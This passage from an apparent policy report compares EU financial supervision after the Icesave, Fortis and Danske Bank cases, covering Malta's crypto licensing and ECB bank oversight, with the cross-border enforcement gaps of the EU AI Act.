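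### Who paid the depositors

British and Dutch institutions paid depositors first. The EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2013) records that private savers in Britain received all their money, while the Netherlands paid up to €100,000 per depositor. Iceland transferred domestic deposits to a new state-owned bank, so Icelandic customers kept their savings. Britain and the Netherlands wanted Iceland to reimburse them for the guaranteed minimum. *The outer reach of state obligations under deposit guarantee schemes* (Petursson and Sigurbjörnsdottir, 2013) mentions that settlement agreements with the two countries went to a referendum twice, and Icelandic voters rejected both.

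The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces EEA law in Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, then took Iceland to the EFTA Court in case E-16/11. With the European Commission's support, it argued that the EU directive on deposit guarantees required the state to ensure that savers received the minimum, even if the guarantee fund had no money. Iceland replied that the directive required it only to set up and supervise a fund that the banks would pay for, and that no such fund could survive the collapse of almost an entire banking system.

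In January 2013 the court ruled for Iceland, holding that the directive did not oblige the state itself to pay depositors in a systemic crisis of that magnitude. It also rejected a claim that Iceland had discriminated against foreign savers by moving only domestic deposits to the new bank. Sanchez-Graells objected in *A bunch of perfectly useless deposit-guarantee schemes will do* that the ruling made deposit guarantees much less effective across Europe. But Norway had reasonably argued to the court that such a large public liability would need clear wording in the law. The directive had tied the guarantee to the home country because that country supervised the bank, but it did not ensure that the guarantee was worth anything.

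The final losses were smaller than expected in 2008. Iceland's emergency legislation had put depositors' claims ahead of those of most other creditors, and Landsbanki's estate finished repaying these priority claims in January 2016. Britain therefore waited more than seven years for some of its money.

### The break-up of Fortis

Fortis had the opposite structure from Icesave. Its main banks in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg were separate companies, and each country's supervisor had direct access to the local bank. The Belgian authority led supervision of the group. But the banks depended on one another, because the Belgian bank owned most of the Dutch and Luxembourg business.

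On Friday 26 September 2008, after days of falling share prices and withdrawals, the head of Fortis in Luxembourg sent the country's budget minister a message. The bank's managers did not know whether they could open on Monday, according to Delano's *2008, the rescue of Fortis and Dexia*. Officials from Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and the European Central Bank negotiated over the weekend and announced a rescue of €11.2 billion on 29 September. The joint rescue was already organised along national lines. Belgium put €4.7 billion into the Belgian bank. The Belgian finance minister stressed that this was "a Benelux agreement" but added that the governments were taking control of "the three banks in the three countries", according to Lanka Business Online's *Belgium, Luxembourg, Netherlands partially nationalise Fortis*.

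The capital injection did not stop the withdrawals, and cooperation then broke down, according to *Belgium* (2024), a Yale case study of the restructuring. On 3 October the Dutch government bought Fortis's Dutch banking and insurance operations for €16.8 billion. DW's *Benelux Governments Break Up Fortis Group* (2008) reports that critics complained of haste and secrecy. The Belgian government took over the rest of the Belgian bank and arranged to sell most of it to the French bank BNP Paribas, which also acquired a majority of the Luxembourg bank. Fortis shareholders went to court over the injection and the nationalisation, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad Hoc Capital Injections*.

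EU finance ministries, central banks and supervisors had prepared for such a case by signing a memorandum of understanding on cross-border crises, which had taken effect only months earlier, in June 2008. Countries were supposed to share the cost of a rescue according to the economic damage each would suffer and the supervisory powers each held. For Fortis, these two principles implied different ways to divide the cost, because the damage would have spread across all three countries but Belgium led the supervision. The memorandum had no formula for combining the principles and no legal force, so the governments had to negotiate from scratch over a weekend. It also gave none of them a reason to stay in the joint rescue once a national solution looked safer.

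The national solutions protected depositors, so in that respect the break-up succeeded. But it also ended the group and, for a week, left nobody sure who was backing it.

### Why a home supervisor may not act

The weak incentive in Schoenmaker's model of bank rescues also affects prevention. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a bank's failure would cost Europe 100 in all, including 20 for the home country. The home country could prevent the failure at a cost of 30, which covers supervisors' time, lost business and a quarrel with an important local company. Europe as a whole would gain 70, but the home country would end up 10 worse off, because it would bear a cost of 30 to avoid a loss of 20. A supervisor that considers only national interests would therefore not act.

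The other countries stand to lose 80, so they could pay the home country 15 to act, and everybody would be better off. Such a deal is unlikely in practice. Host countries can't see the bank's files, so they don't know how large the danger is or whether the home supervisor is doing the work they paid for. Each would also prefer the others to pay.

The law can instead make the home country liable for part of the damage abroad. If the home country had to pay 25 of the 80, a failure would cost it 45 and prevention would be worthwhile. Making the home country responsible for deposit guarantees could have had this effect. But liability changes a government's behaviour only if the government can pay and believes it will have to. Iceland could not have paid the full amount in 2008, and the EFTA Court later ruled that it did not have to.

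Iceland is in one respect a poor illustration of the incentive problem, because even a supervisor who cared only about Icelanders had every reason to act. By March 2009, 93% of the country's commercial banking sector had failed. The Special Investigation Commission's evidence suggests that officials underestimated the danger and that nobody was in charge, so better incentives alone would probably not have saved Landsbanki. The incentive problem is easier to see in the request that Britain accept a subsidiary with too few assets, and in how quickly the Fortis rescue split along national lines.

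### The de Larosière report and the reforms of 2010

In 2008 the EU's supervisors cooperated mainly through three committees of national authorities: CEBS for banking, CESR for securities markets and CEIOPS for insurance and pensions. The committees advised the Commission and encouraged their members to apply EU rules consistently, but no member had to follow their guidance.

The de Larosière report of February 2009, named after the former head of the International Monetary Fund who chaired the group, did not consider supervision a primary cause of the crisis, but it found serious supervisory failures. The committees had too few staff, and their early attempts to have supervisors review one another's work had been ineffective. National authorities had very different powers. Host countries lacked an adequate way to challenge a home supervisor's decisions, and the report used the Icelandic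 banks as its example.

The group wanted national supervisors to keep most of the daily work. It proposed turning the three committees into European authorities that could settle disputes between home and host supervisors with binding decisions. It warned that countries might otherwise restrict branches of banks from countries whose supervisors they distrusted, which would split up the single market. For cases like Icesave, it suggested that host countries be allowed to ask whether the home country's guarantee fund was large enough, and to curb a branch's growth early if the answer was unsatisfactory. It also wanted deposit guarantees to be equally generous throughout the EU, with banks paying into the funds in advance.

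It was more cautious about who should pay for a cross-border rescue. It recommended adding more detailed criteria to the 2008 memorandum, such as each country's share of a bank's deposits or assets, but rejected a common European deposit fund as too difficult politically and practically. It also opposed letting the European Central Bank (ECB) supervise individual banks, partly because a crisis would entangle the ECB with many national treasuries. The EU later gave the ECB this role for the largest banks.

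The European Parliament and the member states adopted most of the new structure in November 2010. In January 2011, the three European Supervisory Authorities replaced the committees and had limited powers to bind national supervisors. Deposit guarantees rose to €100,000 in every member state at the end of 2010. These reforms addressed the problems exposed by Icesave better than those exposed by Fortis. A host supervisor could now take a dispute to a European authority, but no European authority could make a government pay for a rescue.

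### Whether AI oversight has the same weakness

Nothing in the AI Act makes a country pay for the harm that a local company's AI system causes abroad. Suppose a Portuguese firm sells a recruitment tool that unfairly rejects older applicants, mostly in Spain and France. If the Portuguese authority investigates, Portugal pays for the work and may lose some jobs, while most of the people protected live elsewhere. The authority therefore has the same incentives as the home supervisor in the illustration.

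Unlike the FSA, however, the Spanish authority can step in itself. For AI systems under national supervision, the Act thus avoids the main legal weakness that Icesave exposed, but another incentive problem remains. Suppose a system causes harm of 100, spread evenly over the 27 member states, and investigating it costs 30. Each country loses less than 4, so none has a reason to investigate alone, although all have the power to. If the investigation cost only 3, it would be worthwhile for every country, but each would still prefer another to go first.

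The AI Board closely resembles the old committees because it can advise national authorities but not overrule them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states in recital 4 that the Commission and national authorities should avoid inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement of sectoral and national laws. Its recitals task the Board with recommending common objectives for AI literacy, which is useful but would not help two authorities that disagree about a dangerous product. If the Board were the only European body involved, the AI Act would repeat the arrangement that failed in 2008. But the Commission can make binding decisions, both through the AI Office and in disputes over national bans.

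Articles 79 to 81 govern those bans. Before imposing one, an authority must order the company to correct or withdraw the system, and the company must then correct it everywhere in the EU that it has sold the system. A Spanish order can therefore protect applicants in France too, even if no country imposes a ban.

Landsbanki could largely choose its supervisor by opening a branch instead of a subsidiary. An AI provider might similarly try to escape the strictest rules by classifying its system as not high-risk. Under Article 80 of the AI Act, any authority with sufficient reason to doubt that classification can check it, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules if the classification is wrong, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

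If the FSA had had such powers over banks, it could have stopped Icesave from taking new deposits in Britain without arguing about liquidity. An EU-wide decision might still have come too late. The AI Act allows the company 15 working days and the Commission six months, which together almost exactly match the time between the FSA's talks with Landsbanki in mid-March 2008 and the closure of the branch in early October. A ban immediately protects the country that imposes it, and other countries can act on their own evidence, but a country that waits for the Commission may go unprotected for months.

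If an authority never starts an evaluation, the Commission can take its country to court for breaching EU law, but that usually takes years. A national authority still depends on the AI Office for systems that only the Office supervises, just as the Dutch central bank depended on another supervisor.

Finance and AI differ most in how harm affects governments. When a bank fails, a finance ministry may have to find billions within days, and voters know whom to blame. Harm from AI is often diffuse. Thousands of people in several countries may each lose a job interview without learning that software rejected them, and no government has to pay for the harm. Governments therefore feel less pressure to supervise AI well or to repair the supervisory system after a failure. A slow procedure does less damage when harm builds up over months than when savers are rushing to withdraw their money, but an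 AI system that helps criminals attack hospital computers could cause serious harm within hours.

AI supervisors are also freer to voice concerns. A supervisor who publicly doubts a bank may start a run that destroys it, which is one reason banking authorities keep their concerns to themselves. A public warning about a recruitment tool may drive away customers, but it does not make the tool more dangerous. National AI authorities could therefore share their suspicions with one another, and often with the public, much earlier than bank supervisors did in 2008.

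## When European authorities must correct a national supervisor: Danske Bank and Malta's crypto licences

The reforms of 2010 gave the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) legal powers to correct a national supervisor, which the old committees had lacked. But national supervisors still vote on whether to use most of these powers, and have rarely chosen to. In 2019 they rejected a finding that the Danish and Estonian authorities had broken EU law in supervising Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch had handled about €200 billion in suspicious payments. In 2025 the EU's securities markets authority, ESMA, used a milder method, a review, after Malta licensed a crypto company too readily. The review took about three months, but ESMA could not use it to withdraw the licence.

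### From guidelines to emergency powers

The three ESAs have the same tools. The mildest are guidelines, which national authorities may decline to follow if they give their reasons, a rule known as "comply or explain". If an authority declines, the ESA publishes that fact. Each authority has two months to tell the ESA whether it complies or intends to comply. Mondaq's *ESMA sharpens MiCA implementation* describes this requirement for guidelines on the competence of staff at crypto companies.

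In a peer review, staff from the ESA and national authorities examine how one or more authorities do a particular job. They grade the work and recommend improvements. An authority can ignore the recommendations, but the ESA publishes the main findings and later checks what has changed.

The breach of Union law procedure, in Article 17 of the founding regulations, applies when a national authority has failed to apply EU law. The Commission, the European Parliament or another national authority can ask for an investigation, and the ESA can start one itself. A panel then decides whether to propose a finding of a breach. It consists of the ESA's chair and six members of the Board of Supervisors from countries whose authorities are not under investigation, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Banking Authority's refusal to grant public access*. The full board, in which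 each member state has one vote, accepts or rejects the proposal by simple majority.

If the board approves, the ESA sends the national authority a recommendation. If the authority has not complied after a month, the Commission may send it a formal opinion. If the authority ignores that too, the ESA can in some cases directly order the bank or other firm to obey the law.

Article 19 provides binding mediation for disputes between authorities that EU law requires to cooperate, such as a home and a host supervisor. The ESA first helps them agree. If they don't agree by its deadline, its Board of Supervisors can settle the dispute. Article 18 goes furthest, because it lets an ESA tell national authorities what to do in an emergency, but only after the Council, where the member states' governments meet, has declared one.

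The Council did not declare such an emergency even during the euro crisis or the Covid pandemic. Binding decisions under Article 19 have been rare, although the possibility of one may persuade some authorities to settle. The European Court of Auditors' *EU efforts to fight money laundering in the banking sector are fragmented* (2021) reports that the European Banking Authority (EBA) had received 48 requests or complaints under Article 17 since 2015. Nine concerned money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime by passing them through the regular economy). The EBA had investigated two of the nine and found one breach, by Malta. It had never opened a money laundering investigation on its own initiative.

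The procedure has had some effect in other fields. In 2014 the EBA issued a recommendation finding that Bulgarian authorities had wrongly kept savers from their guaranteed deposits, although the Court of Justice later declared part of it invalid. In 2022 the insurance authority, EIOPA, used Article 17 against Slovakia's central bank over its supervision of the insurer Novis, and the central bank withdrew Novis's licence the following year.

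### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske is a Danish bank, and its Estonian business was a branch rather than a separate company. The Danish supervisor was therefore responsible for judging whether the whole bank was sound and well managed, as Iceland's supervisor had been for Landsbanki. The Estonian supervisor was responsible for checking that the branch followed anti-money-laundering rules. To see how serious the problem was, somebody had to combine what the Estonians could learn about the branch's customers with what the Danes could learn about the bank's managers.

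Between 2007 and 2015, around €200 billion in suspicious transactions from sources in Estonia, Russia and Latvia passed through Danske Bank's Estonian branch, according to Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA's Proposal* (2021). Nobody has established how much of it came from crime, though some reports call the whole sum dirty money. The Estonian supervisor ordered the bank to improve its controls in 2015, about eight years after the payments began, and later shut the branch, according to its account in MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021).

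The Commission asked the EBA to investigate both supervisors in September 2018, after the scandal had become public. After preliminary inquiries, the EBA opened a formal investigation on 18 February 2019. Its staff identified four breaches of EU banking and money laundering law between 2007 and 2014, and the panel sent a draft recommendation to the Board of Supervisors.

The board rejected the draft on 16 April 2019. Only the French authority voted for it. Thirteen voted against, including the Danish and Estonian authorities, and the other 14 abstained or were absent. The public did not learn how each country had voted until October 2021, after a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU bodies.

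### Why the board rejected the finding

The EBA's interim chair gave the board's reasons ten days later in a letter to the Commission, *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law under Article 17* (2019). Several members accepted that, with hindsight, the two authorities had supervised the bank badly, but did not think this amounted to a breach of the law. Many also considered the duties in the directives too vague to support a finding of breach. For example, a directive might tell two authorities to cooperate closely without saying when one must warn the other or what must happen after a warning.

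According to the minutes that Vixio describes, many members also disputed the facts. They thought that the Danes and Estonians had cooperated well and that the draft relied too heavily on warnings from a country outside the EU. Some suggested a peer review or a report on lessons learned, which could criticise the supervisors without accusing them of breaking the law. The Danish FSA (2019), Denmark's supervisor, called the events in Estonia very grave but insisted that it had followed EU law and that Article 17 was the wrong instrument.

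Critics thought the supervisors had protected one another. Giegold, then a Green member of the European Parliament, argued in *Danske Bank* that they had disregarded their legal duty to act only in the European interest. He wanted the Commission to take Denmark and Estonia to court instead. Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commission vice-president responsible for financial regulation, said the EBA had to change how it decided such cases, according to City A.M.'s *EU needs to overhaul money laundering safeguards, top official says*.

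The Court of Auditors provided the best support for the critics' view. It found written evidence that somebody had tried to lobby panel members while they were considering their draft. It also judged that the EBA's staff had investigated thoroughly and on time. The EBA refused to show the Commission any documents before the meeting, and the Commission's representative was not present for the discussion.

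The legal objection was still serious. The Commission concluded later in 2019 that the case raised questions about how to hold supervisors accountable under directives that set only minimum standards. If the law did not specify what the Danish supervisor had to do about a warning from Tallinn, a court might well have agreed with the board. But the vote is weak evidence that the supervisors did nothing unlawful, because most of the voters ran similar authorities and might face an investigation themselves. Fewer than half of the 28 authorities voted against the proposal, although Jesper Berg, who headed the Danish supervisor, told MLex that the "massive vote" against it showed that there had been no breach.

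The result is harder to explain because six of the panel's members also sat on the board. The draft received only one vote, so at least five of them did not support it in the end. Some may have opposed it in the panel too, and others may have changed their minds during the debate. The lobbying may also have influenced the vote.

The two supervisors' own votes attracted the most criticism, although the board would still have rejected the draft by 11 votes to 1 without them. The Ombudsman considered their participation a conflict of interest, and objected to Malta's vote in its own case in 2018 for the same reason. The EBA replied that its founding regulation had not allowed it to exclude them, and that the Commission had given the same advice when the authorities were being set up. Yet the EBA had barred members from voting when they had what its rules called a material conflict. The Ombudsman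 saw no reason to treat an interest in defending one's own institution as less serious.

The EBA and the Ombudsman also disagreed about keeping votes secret. The EBA argued that members would face more pressure to follow national interests if their votes were public. The Ombudsman thought that secrecy made pressure from other members more likely. The Danske case supports the Ombudsman, since the votes were secret and the lobbying happened anyway.

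The rejection also affected cases unrelated to Danske. The EBA declined two other requests from the Commission to investigate, partly because it saw no substantial prospect of success after the earlier decision. It took 13 and 26 months to answer them, and in one case it had gathered no evidence.

The successful case concerned Pilatus Bank in Malta. In July 2018 the board found that Malta's Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit, which checks compliance with money laundering rules, had breached EU law. The unit described the steps it was taking, but the Commission considered them inadequate and issued a formal opinion on what else was necessary. The Court of Auditors found that the EBA and the Commission had worked together well. The procedure can therefore work as the legislators intended, but only if a majority of supervisors is willing to condemn a peer.

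### The reform of 2019 and the Anti-Money Laundering Authority

EU legislators were already reforming the ESAs when the board voted. Pervenche Berès, who led the European Parliament's work on the reform, had wanted each authority to have an executive board with independent members, according to social-ecologie.eu's *Danske Bank the scandal proves the urgent need of independent authorities*. Giegold reports that most large groups in the Parliament wanted this board to decide when members of the Board of Supervisors had a conflict of interest. The member states saw the idea as a restriction on their sovereignty and blocked it.

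The reform that took effect in January 2020 was more modest. It made the EBA responsible for leading and coordinating the financial sector's fight against money laundering. It also required members with a conflict of interest to stay out of discussions and votes. The EBA's new policy applies this to any member from the same country as the accused authority, so the Danish and Estonian members could not vote on a case like Danske today. Excluding them would not have changed the result in 2019, however. The Court of Auditors concluded that the main weaknesses in the EBA's governance remained.

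The EU then decided to move the EBA's anti-money-laundering responsibilities to a separate authority. The Commission proposed the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in 2021, and the legislators adopted the law in 2024. AMLA started work in Frankfurt in July 2025. The EBA was due to hand over these responsibilities at the end of that year, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA publishes 2024 annual report on supervisory convergence* (2025).

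AMLA has much of what the Parliament had wanted for the ESAs. Its executive board, made up of a chair and five other full-time members, makes decisions about the firms AMLA supervises. The heads of national authorities sit on a separate general board and can comment on drafts of these decisions. AMLA will directly supervise about 40 financial institutions, chosen from those that operate in at least six member states and carry the highest risk. National authorities will still supervise the rest. If a national authority fails to deal with serious breaches at a firm, AMLA can ask the Commission for permission to take over the firm's supervision.

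AMLA will not start this direct supervision until 2028, according to Vaterland's *EU intensiviert Kampf gegen Geldwäsche*. Most of the new rules for firms apply from 10 July 2027 (International Banker, *One Rulebook, One Supervisor*, 2026). They are in a regulation, which applies directly in every country. Almost all the old rules were in directives, which each country first had to turn into national law. The change should make it harder for a supervisor to argue that its duties were unclear.

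In 2026, AMLA has mostly been writing the detailed rules. It has finalised three sets of draft technical standards for companies. One of them, the *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), specifies what firms must find out about their customers. The EBA saved time by doing much of the groundwork before the handover. Even so, direct supervision will start 13 years after the suspicious payments through Danske's branch ended and almost nine years after the board's vote.

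### A crypto licence in Malta

Since the end of 2024, the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has required companies that trade or hold crypto-assets for customers to obtain a licence from a national authority. Companies already operating under national law had up to 18 months to get one. As in banking, a licence from one member state allows a company to operate throughout the EU, so a French customer may depend on checks made by Maltese officials.

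Malta was the first to grant such licences to major companies, licensing the trading platforms OKX and Crypto.com on 27 January 2025. CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process* counted five licences issued by Malta, 12 by Germany and 11 by the Netherlands. Other supervisors were therefore less concerned about the total than about how such a small authority had managed to check large companies so quickly.

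In April 2025 ESMA's Board of Supervisors ordered a fast peer review of how the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) had licensed one company and begun to supervise it. ESMA published an executive summary on 10 July without naming the company. The reviewers gave the MFSA the top grade, "fully meeting expectations", for its organisation and resources. The MFSA "largely" met expectations in continuing supervision but only "partially" in licensing, as BusinessNow.mt reported.

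According to Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations*, the reviewers thought that the MFSA should have examined the application more thoroughly. It had granted the licence while material issues were unresolved. They also recommended that all national authorities look more closely at issues such as an applicant's expected growth rate, conflicts of interest between its services, and its reliance on other companies in its group for technology. But they praised the MFSA for recruiting and training crypto specialists. The grades therefore suggest that the MFSA had the staff to find the problems but did not wait for the company to solve them.

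ESMA's criticism was mild enough that the MFSA (2025) welcomed the review and publicised it as confirmation that Malta was "largely meeting expectations" overall. The MFSA pointed to its seven years of experience with crypto companies and to more than 200 inspections in 2024 across all the firms it supervised. It promised to follow the recommendations but did not mention the lower grade for licensing.

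The review was still much faster than anything the EBA had achieved on money laundering, and it criticised an authority by name while the company was new to the market. Reviewers didn't have to prove that the MFSA had broken the law, so they could avoid the dispute that ended the Danske case. ESMA had already done a similar fast review of Germany's supervisors in 2020, after the payments company Wirecard collapsed.

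The French, Austrian and Italian market supervisors were not reassured, and on 15 September 2025 they jointly asked for ESMA to supervise the most significant crypto companies itself. Harneys' *European authorities advocate for a stronger MiCA framework* (2025) reports that the three had seen significant differences in how national authorities supervised crypto companies in the first months of MiCA. The French authority also considered trying to block some companies licensed in other countries from operating in France. The de Larosière report had warned in 2009 that distrust between supervisors could split up the single market in this way. The European Central Bank went further in November 2026 and backed ESMA supervision of all crypto companies, according to CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026).

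### Whether convergence work changes practice

Counting what the ESAs produce is easier than measuring its effect. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the EBA's convergence report for 2024 covers a supervisory handbook, workshops and joint priorities for examining banks. These may well help, but a supervisor that uses them can still approve a weak application.

Declarations of compliance are not much better evidence. When the Court of Auditors checked how three countries had written a money laundering directive into national law, it found some had overstated their progress. National authorities have a similar reason to exaggerate when they tell an ESA they follow its guidelines, and less to fear because the guidelines aren't binding.

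The auditors found one clear improvement, in the amount of information about money laundering that the ECB received. In January 2019 the ECB and national authorities signed an agreement on sharing this information. From then until November, national authorities sent the ECB nothing on any large bank as part of its regular annual assessment, although they sent some information at other times. Between December 2019 and June 2020 the ECB received 152 sets of information on 110 banks. The agreement probably contributed to the increase, but the ECB had also set up a team of six to coordinate the exchanges, and the Danske scandal had given everybody a reason to take part.

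The same audit found much less progress in how supervisors assessed risk. National authorities still used different scales and criteria to score a bank's money laundering risk, so a medium score in one country could mean something else in another. The auditors blamed this mainly on directives that set only minimum standards, and considered the EBA's guidance too general. Supervisors seem to converge more easily on tasks that anyone can check, such as sending a report, than on judgements about how much risk is acceptable. But the evidence comes from one field and a short period, and the auditors did not compare countries with and without such an agreement.

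### Who can correct an AI authority

No European body has powers equivalent to Article 17 over the market surveillance authorities that enforce the AI Act. If the Portuguese authority received good evidence that a local company's recruitment tool rejects older applicants, and closed the case without testing the tool, the AI Board could advise it. But neither the Board nor the AI Office could find that the authority had failed in its duties and tell it to reopen the case. AMLA can take over from a national supervisor with the Commission's permission, but the AI Office could do so here only if the tool were one it supervises anyway.

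The AI Act has a partial equivalent of Article 19, because the Commission makes a binding decision when countries disagree about a national ban. But many disputes arise before any ban. For instance, the Spanish authority might ask the Portuguese one for the company's test results. Under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which also applies to AI systems, the Portuguese authority can refuse if it shows that answering would seriously disrupt its own work. An ESA could settle such a dispute between bank supervisors, but the Spanish authority would have to persuade the Portuguese one or investigate without its help.

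That leaves the infringement procedure, in which the Commission takes a member state to the Court of Justice. Even the early stages can be slow, as the Court of Auditors' sample shows. One country missed a June 2017 deadline for adopting all the necessary anti-money-laundering laws. The Commission sent a formal notice in January 2018 and a second warning in March 2019, referred the case to the Court of Justice in July 2020, and closed it that October. The Commission aimed to finish the checks that come before any such procedure within six months, but in the three countries sampled, the checks and procedures together took 20 to 40 months. Those cases concerned missing legislation, which is fairly easy to prove. To show that an authority supervises badly, the Commission would need evidence from that authority's files.

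The AI Act is a regulation, so countries can't delay most of it by failing to pass laws. But that does not solve the problem the EBA's board raised in the Danske case. The regulation on market surveillance requires authorities to carry out appropriate checks on an adequate scale, and an authority with three inspectors could argue that its few checks were adequate. A European body with the power to correct that authority would first need clearer duties to enforce, such as a deadline for deciding whether to investigate a well-documented complaint.

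The Spanish authority can investigate the tool itself, so the lack of an equivalent to Article 17 matters most when every authority waits for another to act.

If the EU added such a procedure, copying the ESAs' version would probably achieve little. The national representatives on the AI Board would face the same choice as the EBA's board did in 2019, and excluding the accused country would not be enough. The Commission could decide instead, as it already does on national bans. It has no peers to protect, but the Court of Auditors found that it had no internal guidance on when to ask the EBA for an investigation, and that most of its requests came within days of media reports. An executive board like AMLA's would be more independent of national authorities, but the AI Office has none, and creating one would take new legislation.

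Peer reviews would be much easier to introduce. The regulation on market surveillance already provides for them, though only for authorities that choose to take part. A review like Malta's could examine how an authority handled a single AI system and publish the result within months. The authorities that most need a review may be the least likely to volunteer, so the EU would eventually have to make participation compulsory.

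## Central supervision of large banks by the ECB

The ECB has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014, so the EU no longer has to persuade or correct a national supervisor for these banks. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) found that the ECB was stricter with large German banks than the German authorities had been. But most of the staff who examine the largest banks still work for national authorities, and the ECB has struggled to get enough examiners.

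### Why governments gave up national control

The European Banking Authority (EBA) announced a stress test of Europe's banks on 13 January 2011, less than two weeks after it was established (*EU-wide stress testing 2011*, 2011). In a stress test, banks and supervisors calculate how much capital each bank would have left after an imagined recession. This one used the core tier 1 ratio, a bank's best-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Dexia (2011), a Franco-Belgian bank that lent mainly to local governments, reported capital of €17.0 billion and risk-weighted assets of €140.8 billion at the end of 2010, a ratio of 12.1%.

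In the stress test's hypothetical recession, Dexia's capital ratio fell only to 10.4%, far above the pass mark of 5%. Only eight banks did better, according to FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*. The EBA published the results on 15 July 2011, and in October governments had to rescue Dexia. Belgium paid €4 billion for its Belgian bank, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg guaranteed much of the remaining group's borrowing.

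The test assumed that no euro area government would default, although Dexia held a lot of government debt. It also measured capital rather than access to cash, and Dexia had financed long-term loans with short-term borrowing that lenders stopped renewing. The risk weights also made the bank look stronger than it was. Its total assets were about €567 billion, four times its risk-weighted assets, so its capital was only about 3% of its total assets. The European Commission replied that government debt markets had deteriorated since July, as reported in Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). That was true, but a stress test is supposed to allow for such deterioration.

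Bankia, formed by the merger of seven Spanish savings banks, also passed the test, though more narrowly. In May 2012 it restated its 2011 result from a profit of about €300 million to a loss of about €3 billion, and its parent company asked the Spanish state for €19 billion. Borrowing was already expensive for Spain, and in June it asked the other euro area countries for up to €100 billion to support its banks.

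Bankia's rescue threatened to weaken both Spain and its banks. It added to the government's debt, which lowered the value of government bonds. Spanish banks held many of those bonds, so they lost money and might need more help. On 29 June 2012 euro area leaders promised to "break the vicious circle between banks and states" (European Court of Auditors, *Single Supervisory Mechanism*, 2016). They agreed that the euro area's rescue fund could put capital directly into banks once a single supervisor existed. Countries such as Germany did not want to pay for bank failures that other countries' authorities were responsible for preventing. The leaders thus gave up some national control, one of the three goals in Schoenmaker's trilemma.

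EU governments chose the ECB partly for legal reasons. The EU treaties already allowed them to give it supervisory tasks by unanimous vote, so they did not need to amend the treaties. The treaty article that permits this excludes insurers, which remained under national supervision. Finance ministers approved the plan in December 2012. The resulting banking union also has a common authority for winding up failing banks, but deposit guarantees are still national.

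### Which banks the ECB supervises

The Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), the joint system of the ECB and national authorities, divides banks into significant and less significant ones. The ECB directly supervises a bank that meets any of these criteria, most of which appear in Banco de España's *The banks supervised by the ECB under the SSM*:

- its total assets exceed €30 billion
- its assets exceed 20% of its home country's gross domestic product (GDP), unless they are below €5 billion
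- it is one of the three most significant banks in its country
- it has subsidiaries in more than one participating country, and its cross-border assets or liabilities exceed 20% of the total
- it has asked for or received help from the euro area's rescue funds.

A national authority can also propose a bank for ECB supervision if it considers the bank important to the domestic economy. In a country with a GDP of €40 billion, a bank with assets of €9 billion would qualify automatically, although it would be a minor bank in Germany. In March 2023 the ECB supervised 111 banks, which held almost 82% of banking assets in the participating countries, according to the ECB's *Single Supervisory Mechanism*.

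Large banks aren't always risky. Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a public development bank in Germany, had assets well above the €30 billion threshold for ECB supervision, but argued that German supervision was enough because its risk was so low. The Court of Justice rejected its appeal in May 2019. A fixed threshold avoids many arguments of this kind, but it also means the ECB spends time on some very safe banks.

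National authorities supervise the smaller banks from day to day, under the same EU rules. The ECB decides on licences for these banks too. It can also take over supervising any of them if it considers this necessary to ensure consistently high standards (ECB, 2018). In 2019 it took over PNB Banka, a small Latvian bank, at the request of the Latvian supervisor. Less than six months later it declared that the bank was failing.

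### From the supervisory team to the decision

Each significant bank has its own joint supervisory team. An ECB official coordinates it and should normally come from a different country than the bank. National authorities provide sub-coordinators and most of the examiners in the larger teams. If the bank has important subsidiaries in other participating countries, supervisors from those countries also join. In 2016, teams averaged about 44 full-time-equivalent staff for the largest and most complex banks and fewer than 5 for the smallest and least complex.

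The team studies the bank's figures, meets its managers and requests on-site inspections. Once a year it reviews the bank as a whole. According to the BIS, an organisation of central banks, the team scores the bank's business model, governance, and risks to capital and liquidity on a four-point scale, then combines these into an overall score. The review also determines how much capital the bank needs beyond the legal minimum. If the minimum is 8% of risk-weighted assets and the ECB adds 2%, a bank with risk-weighted assets of €100 billion needs €10 billion of capital, before any further buffers.

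The bank can comment on the draft decision, which then goes to the Supervisory Board. The board consists of a chair, a vice-chair, four ECB representatives and the national supervisors. It cannot adopt the decision itself, because the treaties reserve final ECB decisions for the Governing Council, which also sets interest rates. The draft counts as adopted unless the Governing Council objects within a deadline of at most ten working days.

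National supervisors therefore have most of the votes on the ECB's supervisory board, as they did on the EBA's board when it rejected the finding on Danske Bank. But on the ECB's board they vote on what a bank must do, so they don't have to accuse a colleague of breaking the law. An ECB-led team also drafts the decisions, and the board decides similar cases every week, so a member who protects a bank from their own country has to explain why other countries' banks should be treated more strictly.

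Banks pay for ECB supervision through an annual fee that depends on their size and risk. The ECB spent €577.5 million on supervision in 2021, according to the European Court of Auditors' *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement* (2023). That is about €5 million for each bank under direct supervision, although the total includes work on smaller banks.

The ECB is now simplifying this system. In December 2025 it described its reform of the yearly review as well advanced. In June 2026 it announced it would discontinue around 40 of its roughly 130 supervisory publications. Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt (2026), in *Fewer publications, clearer legal status and a more judgement-led model*, see this as a move towards supervision that relies more on judgement.

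### Was the ECB stricter?

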